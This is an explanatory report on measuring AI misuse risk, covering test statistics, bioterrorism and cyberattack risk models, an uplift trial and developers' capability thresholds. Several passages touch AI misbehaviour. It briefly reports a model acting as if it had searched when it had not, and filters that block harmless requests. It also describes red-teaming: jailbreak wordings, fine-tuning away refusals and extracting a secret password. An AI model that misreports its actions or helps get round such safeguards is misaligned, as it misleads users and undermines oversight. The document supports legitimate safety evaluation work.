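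In an invented example, a review of a program's design makes an assessor 90% sure that the program cannot fail, but the assessor has no opinion about how often it would fail if it can. The program then passes 1,000 independent tests. A faulty program that failed once in 100 uses would almost certainly have failed a test, and one that failed once in a million uses would add very little risk. The most pessimistic assumption is a failure rate between these, at about one in 1,000 uses. Under that assumption, the chance that the program fails on its next use is about 1 in 25,000. If the assessor had been only 50% sure of the design, the chance would be about 1 in 3,600.

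The method helps, but not enough to reach aviation's limit. To bring the chance of failure on the next use down to one in a billion, the assessor who was 90% sure would still need about 39 million clean tests. At one hour each they would take about 4,500 years. (The comparison with 340,000 years is rough, because one figure is the chance of failure on the next use and the other comes from a 95% bound on the failure rate.)

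The method would give no useful answer unless the assessor had confidence in the design, and it's hard to see where that confidence would come from for a language model. Engineers can check a short control program line by line, but nobody can inspect billions of parameters and conclude with 90% confidence that a model will never give dangerous help. The example also assumes that the tests are statistically independent. Salako and Muhammad warn that software failures are often correlated, and that small departures from independence significantly affected the results in earlier work with a more general model.

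### Why the bound fails against an attacker

Tests of a model's safeguards are rarely independent. If 1,000 test requests consist of ten ways of getting round a refusal, each in 100 wordings, and all the wordings of one method tend to succeed or fail together, the tester has effectively run ten trials. If no request succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is then about 26%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 independent trials would give.

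The bound also holds only when real inputs arrive in the same mixture as the tests. For ordinary use, a developer can come close to this. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations between people and OpenAI's models. They kept each conversation up to one of the user's messages, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. Across three releases, their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they measured after release. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for cases in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. They predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2.

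Even a sample of this size can miss a catastrophe. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. Their sample also left out business customers, programmers who connect to the models directly, and users who did not let OpenAI use their data, a group that anyone planning a crime has a reason to be in.

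Attackers search for inputs that work instead of sending a typical mix of inputs, and they also use methods invented after the testing. A clean test record is no evidence about those newer methods.

Attackers can also share methods, so a failure rate alone can't predict the number of failures. Suppose 1,000 people each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way past a model's safeguards. If they work alone and don't share what they find, about one succeeds on average. If they do share, there is a 63% chance that at least one person finds a method, and then all 1,000 have it. The expected number who get through rises from 1 to about 630, although the model and each attacker's skill are the same.

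### Giving the test team more than an attacker would have

Testers can deliberately look for the worst case, as attackers do. If a team with more skill, money and access than any likely misuser cannot get dangerous help from a model, weaker misusers probably can't either. This reasoning doesn't require an estimate of the failure rate. It does require defining an assumed attacker, as nuclear security does, and using a test team at least as strong as that attacker.

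OpenAI used this approach before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an adversary with technical expertise, good infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, who could collect specialised data and train gpt-oss further but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers acted as this adversary, using OpenAI's best training methods. They produced a version that almost never refused harmful requests, and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

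They compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of the practical knowledge that laboratory workers learn by experience, and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model that was already available.

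In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the exercises on simulated computer networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each problem to solve 75% of a set of professional hacking competition problems. They thought that well-resourced attackers could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

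OpenAI placed gpt-oss below the High level because it had concluded that o3 was below that level and the altered gpt-oss was on average no more capable than o3. An error about o3 would carry over to gpt-oss. Most of the tests also used harmless tasks as stand-ins for difficult steps in an attack, and some results were uncertain by several percentage points. The NRC's estimates and its bound differed by a factor of 120, whereas gpt-oss was about level with its benchmark, o3, on the outside tests.

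A search like this finds the most that one team got out of a model, and another team may get more. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short because their training data were limited and their tools were simple. They add that an adversary might restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The result is an upper bound only if the team's advantages over a real adversary outweigh these shortcomings.

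The evidence about marginal risk is somewhat stronger, because one known error makes the estimate more cautious. Wallace and colleagues did not give competing open-weight models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier. They also warned that a series of such releases could make open models dangerous even if no single release added much capability.

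If users can alter a model, ordinary tests, in which an evaluator sends requests and reads the answers, establish only a lower bound on the worst case. Even tests that include hostile further training cover only one kind of alteration. Tse and colleagues point out that users can also edit a model's parameters directly or merge it with other models, and that current safeguards typically fail across this range of alterations.

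A test team's advantage also shrinks over time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) observes that the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones has narrowed considerably. Attackers who get better models can use them to improve an older one, and training that costs millions of dollars today may become cheap. The developer of a hosted model can repeat the worst-case study each year and tighten access if the results change, but a study of open weights has to allow for such advances before release.

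### Forecasting rare answers from a smaller sample

A clean test record contains more information than the rule of three uses. A model that refuses a request may still have a small probability of answering it, and would then answer if someone sent the request often enough. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures this probability for each test request, then uses the highest probabilities in a small sample of requests to forecast the highest in a much larger sample.

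The forecast relies on a pattern from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. In this invented example, testers have measured the top two rows, and the method supplies the others:

| Number of requests | Chance that the most dangerous one gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
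| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

The measured chances are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so the exponent shrank by a third when the number of requests rose tenfold. The forecast assumes that each further tenfold rise will shrink it by a third, to about −2.7 and then −1.8. In practice, the researchers take logarithms twice, which turns this pattern into a straight line, and fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample.

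To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small subsets of the requests and compared them with what happened in larger ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates matter most for safety because they give the developer false confidence.

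Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of many requests gets a harmful answer. In their data, this chance could be high even though no single request worked reliably, because small probabilities added up.

These experiments have limits that matter for release decisions. Most measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because measuring the probability of any useful answer takes much more computation. The larger samples were at most 1,000 times the size of the smaller ones, while a popular model may receive billions of requests a day. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later requests would be of the same kind as the test requests, and that attackers would not adapt to the model's answers.

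Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real requests, with less encouraging results. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, even though no attacker was adapting to the models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

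They explain that deployment can contain a rare kind of request that the sample lacks. Suppose one prompt in 100 million is likely to make a model comply when it should refuse. A sample of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but 10 billion prompts after release would contain about 100. If the model's responses to common prompts reveal little about its responses to the rare kind, a more sophisticated forecast from the same sample won't help.

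Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small sample and a larger one, used the small sample to forecast failures in the larger one, and trained the model to reduce the forecast error. They tested this on a harmless stand-in for misuse, in which a model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. The training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made the worst leaks far less likely.

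Such training needs a constraint, because a forecast can also become accurate when the model gets worse. In one unconstrained version, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to more than 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum prevented this by using only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk. They have tried the method on models of up to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and mostly on artificial tasks. The training also needs examples of the rare prompts, which a developer doesn't have for an attack nobody has thought of yet.

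Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure these probabilities after release, so that the developer can see the maximum rising before the model gives its first harmful answer. This would work only for a hosted model, because its developer receives new kinds of request as users invent them and can still restrict access.

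## Estimating how likely and how harmful misuse of a model would be

Tests can show what help a model will give. To estimate the harm that would follow, a developer must also judge how many people would seek that help with bad intent, what they could do with it and how many people would die if they succeeded. Some of these estimates are based on official statistics, but others are based on little more than opinion.

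Righetti (2025), a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, worked through the whole calculation for one threat scenario in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. In this scenario, one to five people who take no orders from a state or terrorist organisation make and release a known virus, causing an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti multiplies six factors: the number of people with the education and money to try, the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, the share of those who could also do so in the real world, the share who would attempt it in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

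The narrow scenario makes the calculation possible but leaves out states, larger groups and weapons such as anthrax. Righetti therefore suggests treating his results as a lower bound on the total biological risk. Publicity can also influence which scenarios people study. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes how a flurry of media reports, often featuring the heads of companies and think tanks, led to government attention to AI and biological risk.

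### Who could attempt an attack, and who would

The evidence is best for the number of people. Righetti extrapolated from American records of degrees and household wealth to the whole world. He estimates that the equipment would be affordable for about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million people whose highest relevant qualification is a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and 200 million others. His ranges for these groups span factors of four to ten, which is narrow compared with the ranges for the estimates that follow.

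Almost nobody wants to start an epidemic, and the records of those who do are poor. Righetti tried several ways of estimating how many people would attempt it each year:

- Past plots with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, counting only plotters who might have chosen an epidemic if they could, suggest about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates.
- The 32 known plots to assassinate American presidents since the Second World War suggest about 0.1 per million people, if epidemic terrorism is equally common.
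- Surveyed experts and forecasters gave answers for science graduates that ran from about 0.01 to 100 per million.

Righetti settled on 0.03 per million for science graduates, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3, and on a rate ten times higher for trained biologists. Public records may miss most attempts. They contain about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told him the true rate was above 10 a year.

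The historical record is also little help in estimating the final probability. No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, but by the rule of three, 50 years without one would be consistent with a yearly probability as high as 6%. Righetti estimates the yearly probability at 0.15% without further help from AI and about 1% with much more capable AI. Even at a steady 1% a year, there would be a 60% chance of no such epidemic in 50 years.

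The risk depends on persistence as well as intent, because making a virus takes months. Righetti estimates that among people who put in at least one month, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. He drew on the planning times of past terrorists and, as a rough check, on how long people keep up diets and gym memberships. The forecasters he cites expected most of the science graduates who could succeed today to come from the few willing to work for at least six months. A model would therefore add most to the risk by shortening the work enough that the many people who give up early could finish it.

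### The laboratory trial

A model most directly affects the share of people who could make the virus, and experiments can measure this effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to have access to only the internet and 77 to also have access to the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

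Participants spent 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no instruction in the science, and had to work out which materials they needed. The tasks imitated the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

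Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but because so few people succeeded, the 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, at the rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

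Other results suggest that the models gave some help. In the group with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, and for 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people in the group with models reached the stage. In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated an uplift of 1.42-fold on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.32-fold for completing the three core tasks (0.69 to 2.35). Both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect. The first makes an uplift of more than 2.62-fold on a typical task unlikely, at least for these people and these models.

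The models were least reliable at designing DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Two-fifths of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image to one. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so extra use alone would probably not have changed the outcome.

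Novices did much better with AI on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by Scale Labs, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and university researchers, novices worked on some problems for up to 13 hours. Those with language models consistently beat those with only the internet, and beat trained experts on several tests. A developer who relied on written tests alone would have expected Hong's laboratory trial to find a much larger effect than it did.

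The trial could overstate or understate the risk. Hong's team supplied a stocked laboratory, simplified the DNA work and tested the steps separately, so the success rates are weak evidence of whether a novice could do everything alone. But eight weeks is short, most participants had little practice at getting good answers from a model, and the newest models in the trial date from August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Studies like OpenAI's hostile retraining of gpt-oss are meant to provide that estimate.

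### From the laboratory to an epidemic

Someone who can make a virus in a supplied laboratory must still obtain materials, set up a workplace and avoid the police. Righetti looked at a database of 581 attempts by terrorists and other non-state actors to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 (45%) succeeded. Among individuals seeking biological agents, 10 out of 48 (21%) succeeded. Both rates may be too high, because plots that fail early are less likely to be recorded. But people who can succeed in the laboratory are probably also better than average at the other steps, so multiplying the average success rates for the two stages would give too low a combined rate. For the steps outside the laboratory, Righetti settled on a success rate of 65% for trained biologists and 26% for everyone else.

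Experts disagree most sharply about what a released virus would do. The forecasters Righetti surveyed split into two camps over whether anyone already knows of a virus design that could start an epidemic. Righetti put the chance that a released virus would kill more than 10,000 people at 20%. He relied heavily on private conversations for this estimate and withheld some of his reasoning for security reasons.

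Deaths are easier to estimate because natural pandemics provide a record, although the average depends on a few enormous events. The sources Righetti favours imply averages of roughly 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, and he uses 2.5 million. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million lowers the averages to between 0.4 and 1.1 million.

### One estimate, from uplift to yearly probability

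The table applies Righetti's model to the trial's result for science graduates only. It starts with the uplift for the three core tasks, because an attacker has to complete the whole sequence, and assumes that the same ratio applies to making a dangerous virus. The last column divides the top of the 90% range for the running result by the bottom, treating the errors as independent and roughly log-normal (symmetrical when measured in multiples).

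| Factor | Central figure and range | Result so far | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift from the model | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) | 1.32 | 3 |
| Share who could make the virus without it | 1% (0.1% to 4%) | 1.32% | 46 |
| Science graduates with the means | 20 million (10 to 40 million) | 264,000 people | 59 |
| Share who would also succeed outside a laboratory | 26% (10% to 70%) | 69,000 people | 91 |
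| Share who would try in a year | 0.03 per million (0.003 to 0.3) | 1 attack in 490 years | 630 |
| Chance that an attack causes an epidemic | 20% (10% to 40%) | 1 epidemic in 2,400 years | 730 |

The central estimate is a yearly probability of about 0.04%, with a range from 0.0015% to 1.1%. That range spans a factor of more than 700, compared with about three for the laboratory result. Most of the added uncertainty comes from the share of graduates who could make the virus without the model and the share who would try. A larger trial could narrow the first estimate, but it would not measure how many people want to start an epidemic.

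Without the model, the same calculation gives a 0.031% chance of an epidemic each year, so the model's marginal risk is about 0.01 percentage points, or one extra epidemic every 10,000 years. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is about 250 expected deaths a year. The trial's interval alone would allow anything from 240 fewer deaths a year than without the model to about 1,050 more. The model might reduce deaths by wasting novices' time with confident but wrong advice.

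The total for all three groups is about 0.15% without the model, and this addition hardly changes it. If the model helped everyone except trained biologists by the same ratio, the total would rise to about 0.17%. Trained biologists account for roughly three-quarters of the risk in Righetti's starting estimate, because he thinks each of them is far more likely to try and to succeed.

Righetti considered a much stronger future model. He supposed that a trial had found that the model increased the share of science graduates able to make an influenza virus from 1% to 11%, and that a panel had judged its help with attack planning satisfactory. Under these assumptions, the number of people able to carry out the work would rise from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly probability of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% (range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%).

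Nearly half of that increase comes from assuming more attempts, not greater laboratory skill. Righetti assumed that an easier attack would tempt more people, so he doubled the rate of attempts among everyone except trained biologists. Multiplying his central figures gives about 1.1% with this assumption and 0.7% without it. The assumption is plausible, but no uplift trial could test it.

Righetti reports 2,000 expected deaths a year without the stronger model and 14,000 with it, but these figures are medians from many simulations. Expected harm is a mean, and a few very high results pull the mean well above the median. If his results follow a log-normal distribution, the means are about four times higher, or roughly 8,000 and 58,000. A developer that compared the median with a release limit stated in expected deaths could approve a model that exceeds the limit.

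Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed Righetti's estimates and made their own. The median reviewer put the probability at 0.1% without the stronger model and 0.6% with it. Because the reviewers had read his reasoning first, their agreement with him is weaker support than independent estimates would be. The reviewers also disagreed with each other so much that some of their 90% ranges did not overlap.

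### What forecasters expect

Forecasters can also estimate the final probability directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

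Most participants expected AI to reach that milestone after 2030. By April 2025, a few months after the survey, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it. By the experts' estimates, this meant a fivefold increase in risk. But Hong's trial, which included o3, found no clear improvement in novices' ability to finish the work. The experts may have overestimated how well the written test indicates practical help.

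The experts surveyed also estimated the risk from a model that enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate was 1.25%, slightly lower than for the written test, although this practical ability is far more alarming than a good test score. The difference between the medians may be noise, but the lack of a much higher estimate for the practical ability suggests that the experts were reacting to "dangerous AI" in general more than working out what each ability would do.

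The forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% on the assumption that models had safeguards, their weights stayed private, and makers of synthetic DNA were legally required to check customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. A developer can provide only the model safeguards, because it cannot make DNA suppliers check their orders, and it loses most of those safeguards if it publishes the weights. The 0.4% is also only a prediction, because nobody has tested how well these measures work together against attackers.

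In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey by the institute, Parry, Williams and colleagues partly tested forecasters' judgment by asking 77 people to predict the results of Hong's trial before they were reported. The median predictions were a 12% success rate with the internet alone and 27% with language models, but the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%. Superforecasters were the most accurate, predicting 8% and 16%, but they also expected the models to double the success rate.

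The same people estimated the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, defined as one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was again 0.3%, but estimates varied widely. A quarter said 0.005% or less, and another quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Their answers also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so some may have followed the group.

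Parry and colleagues then asked about a more worrying hypothetical trial, in which 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without. In that case, the median risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Righetti's model gives a much steeper increase, about sevenfold when science graduates' laboratory success rises elevenfold. This may be partly because the survey by Parry and colleagues also counts outbreaks caused by laboratory accidents and by attacks from states and experts, which help for novices would hardly affect.

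### Models of cyberattack

Cyberattacks happen constantly, so an analyst has far more cases to count than in biology. But *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management (2025)* cites a systematic review that found a serious lack of data, especially on rare and costly attacks. Many victims keep breaches private, and attackers don't publish their failures. One intrusion can also spread through connected systems, so adding up the damage at each organisation separately may miss much of the harm.

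Murray and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report on disrupting what the company called the first reported cyber-espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. This case shows that capable attackers will use these models. Estimating a rate would also require a count of the attempts that nobody noticed and an estimate of what the same attackers would have achieved with their older tools.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, part of a programme led by the non-profit SaferAI, deals with the shortage of data by building each estimate in stages. It starts with the risk from an attack without AI and divides the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It then estimates how an AI with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill, would change each part of the risk. It combines these estimates in a Bayesian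 network, a diagram of how uncertain quantities depend on one another, and uses repeated random sampling to turn them into a range.

Breaking an attack into steps shows where a model's help would matter. In a made-up example, an attack has three steps with success rates of 90%, 80% and 2%, so the whole attack succeeds 1.44% of the time. A model that made the first two steps certain would raise the overall rate only to 2%, but a model that raised the third step's rate to 20% would increase the overall rate tenfold, to 14.4%. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) identifies navigating a large codebase as a possible bottleneck. A developer who knows the bottleneck can test the model for that skill, even if nobody knows how many attacks to expect.

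Converting a test score into a change in risk still takes judgment. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data* acknowledges that early models must rely heavily on experts, and notes that the NRC uses expert estimates for nuclear plants, although experts there can correct their estimates against long operating records. The SaferAI programme also had language models produce some of the estimates and compared them with those made by people. Agreement between the two would show consistency, but both could still be wrong because they may have learned from the same incomplete reports.

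### When attackers respond to the defences

All these calculations resemble a formula that American officials have used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure against terrorists. It defines risk as threat (the probability of an attack) times vulnerability (the probability that the attack succeeds) times consequence (the damage). In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) argued that methods based on the formula can fail to direct money to where it would reduce risk most.

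The main difficulty is that attackers choose their methods after seeing the defences. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people make 100 attempts a year to misuse a model, 90 by one method and 10 by another. Each attempt has a 10% chance of success and each success kills 10 people, causing 100 deaths a year. The developer then blocks most uses of the popular method, cutting its success rate to 1%. The formula predicts that deaths will fall to 19, but they will stay at 100 if all the attackers switch to the other method.

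Multiplying averages can also rank risks in the wrong order. For example, a model might have a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw. If the flaw exists, 100 people try to exploit it and 20% succeed. If it doesn't, nobody tries, and any attempt would fail. The average number of attempts is 50 and the average success rate is 10%, which suggests five successes. The true average is 10, because people attack only when attacks can work. A second risk with a steady 70 attempts and a 10% success rate would produce seven successes, so multiplying averages ranks it above the first risk even though it produces fewer successes on average.

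If a developer judges one kind of attack improbable and leaves it unguarded, attackers have a reason to choose it, which may make the estimate wrong. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* makes a milder version of this point about cybersecurity, where attackers adapt so quickly that models built on past data soon go out of date.

One option is to analyse attack scenarios without estimating how likely an attack is. The Ninth Circuit accepted this approach for the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, and nuclear regulators use it with the design-basis threat. But scenarios alone can't show whether a risk falls below a limit stated as a yearly probability.

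Another reply is to give a range. Giving a range of 0.02% to 1.4% is more honest than giving only 0.15%, and it discourages a developer from relying on the middle figure. But a range covers only the possibilities its author allowed for. In the example of the two methods, an analyst who assumed that attackers would not switch could put a careful range around the forecast of 19 deaths and still miss the true figure of 100.

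Conditional estimates, which measure how much the model changes the result if somebody makes an attempt, seem more useful for a release decision. In the earlier example of mass-casualty attacks, where a model doubled a 0.1% success rate and each success killed 10,000 people, the model added 10 expected deaths per attempt. It would therefore exceed a release limit of 50 added deaths a year if people made more than five attempts a year. The model needs safeguards whether the true number is 10 or 10,000. If the number might be anywhere from one to 20, the developer can't tell whether the model would exceed the limit without a better estimate of the number of attempts.

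A conditional estimate must still let the attacker choose the best available method. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox recommended two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then picks the defence that leaves the least damage. In the two-method example, such a model would compare blocking one method completely with spending the same money on partial protection against both.

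These models assume a well-informed, rational attacker. That assumption fits organised criminals who break into computers for money better than it fits lone terrorists. The criminals test many targets and move on quickly when one is closed, whereas Righetti found that lone terrorists are often incompetent and that many tell someone about their plans beforehand. A best-response model would probably overestimate the harm lone terrorists do. The simple multiplication may be a tolerable guide for them, as long as nobody publishes a working method that less able people can copy.

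## The capability thresholds AI developers use

A developer can't easily compare a risk with a limit when the low and high estimates of that risk differ by a factor of more than 700. The leading companies therefore mostly set capability thresholds and test each new model against them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the 2026 rewrite of its policy, calls these "if-then" commitments. If a model passes a certain level of ability, the developer adds stricter safeguards.

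### From a threat model to a release

The process starts with a threat model, a description of how somebody could use a model to cause harm. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria. The route to harm must be plausible, OpenAI must be able to measure the ability involved, and the harm must be severe, impossible to achieve with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks meet the criteria. Political persuasion does not. Nuclear weapons are on a list for further research, partly because OpenAI can't study them fully outside classified settings. Because of the second criterion, a danger that nobody knows how to test for gets less attention, however serious it is.

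For each tracked danger, OpenAI sets a capability threshold and chooses automated tests that approximate it. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set beforehand. A model that reaches it may have crossed the capability threshold. The testers try to match the attacker in the threat model. They use the strongest settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and they train the model further if the company plans to publish its weights.

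An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the scores. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the company needs slower and more expensive evidence, such as a laboratory study. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff list the ways the harm could happen, match a safeguard to each and estimate the risk that remains. The committee recommends whether to release the model, and the company's leaders decide.

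A high test score therefore triggers an assessment, and reaching the capability threshold triggers safeguards. The release limit is the weakest part of the scheme, because OpenAI requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that a promise without a stated level of assurance is a weak commitment.

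Tests are most useful if they give some warning before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's early policy required a sixfold buffer between the models it had tested and the next threshold. The company dropped that figure in October 2024 because, according to the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing could not yet support a precise buffer. Google DeepMind sets separate alert levels below its thresholds to provide early warning.

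### What each framework counts as too much help

OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It uses these figures to decide which dangers to track, but they are not a risk threshold because OpenAI attaches no probability to them.

Anthropic's threshold for existing weapons refers to "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and its threshold for novel weapons refers to events at least comparable to COVID-19. Neither gives a number of deaths. In its reports on individual models, Anthropic calls these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, for "chemical and biological". The table compares them with OpenAI's two levels for the same kinds of weapon.

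| Threshold | Who gets the help | What they can do with it | What crossing it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A novice with basic relevant training | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Strong security, and strong safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or have the model make a biological threat from start to finish | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
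| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with, for example, a science degree | Make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it | Filters on dangerous requests, checks on exempt users, repeated attack tests and tighter security |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-funded team | Design and deploy a novel weapon without one of the few specialists it would otherwise need | The same strength of protection for more kinds of request, and advice to governments |

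Two of these thresholds use a fixed baseline. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic gives, as an example baseline for CB-2, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents the creep that occurs when a developer compares each release with the one before. However, it gets harder to use over time, because experimenters can keep participants away from current AI but can't easily give them the internet as it was in 2021.

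For cyberattacks, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a novel attack on such targets when given only a goal. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The company still put cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, because it judged that models of that class posed a substantial risk of helping malicious users.

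Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each set different thresholds in the frameworks they published in 2025. In Google DeepMind's September 2025 version, a model reaches the first level for biological and similar weapons if its help to people with low or medium resources would add expected harm on a severe scale. This wording is the closest to a true risk threshold, though the company didn't define "severe" with a figure. Before releasing a model that reaches this level, the company must review whether the safeguards are adequate.

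Meta's framework of February 2025 started from a list of catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could produce them. If a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the scenarios, and Meta could not reduce the risk, the company would stop developing it. If the model gave significant help without making the whole scenario possible, Meta would not release it until safeguards had lowered the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", a model could meet the threshold for stopping development one year and not the next if a competitor had since released something similar.

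xAI set the clearest numerical threshold in its August 2025 framework, which required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests on restricted subjects before release. This threshold limits how often the safeguards fail, and it is the same for a weak model as for one that could guide a novice through making a weapon. A model that answered 4% of such requests would pass, although a persistent user might get an answer by asking again.

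### Treating a model as dangerous without proof

OpenAI has several times applied safeguards before it was sure a model needed them. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it did the same for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the High level.

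A precautionary classification reverses the burden of proof in the written definition, so somebody has to show that the model doesn't give meaningful help rather than that it does. The reversal makes sense when safeguards cause few problems compared with the harm, but they do cause some. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it acknowledged that its filters were stricter than ideal and sometimes blocked harmless requests.

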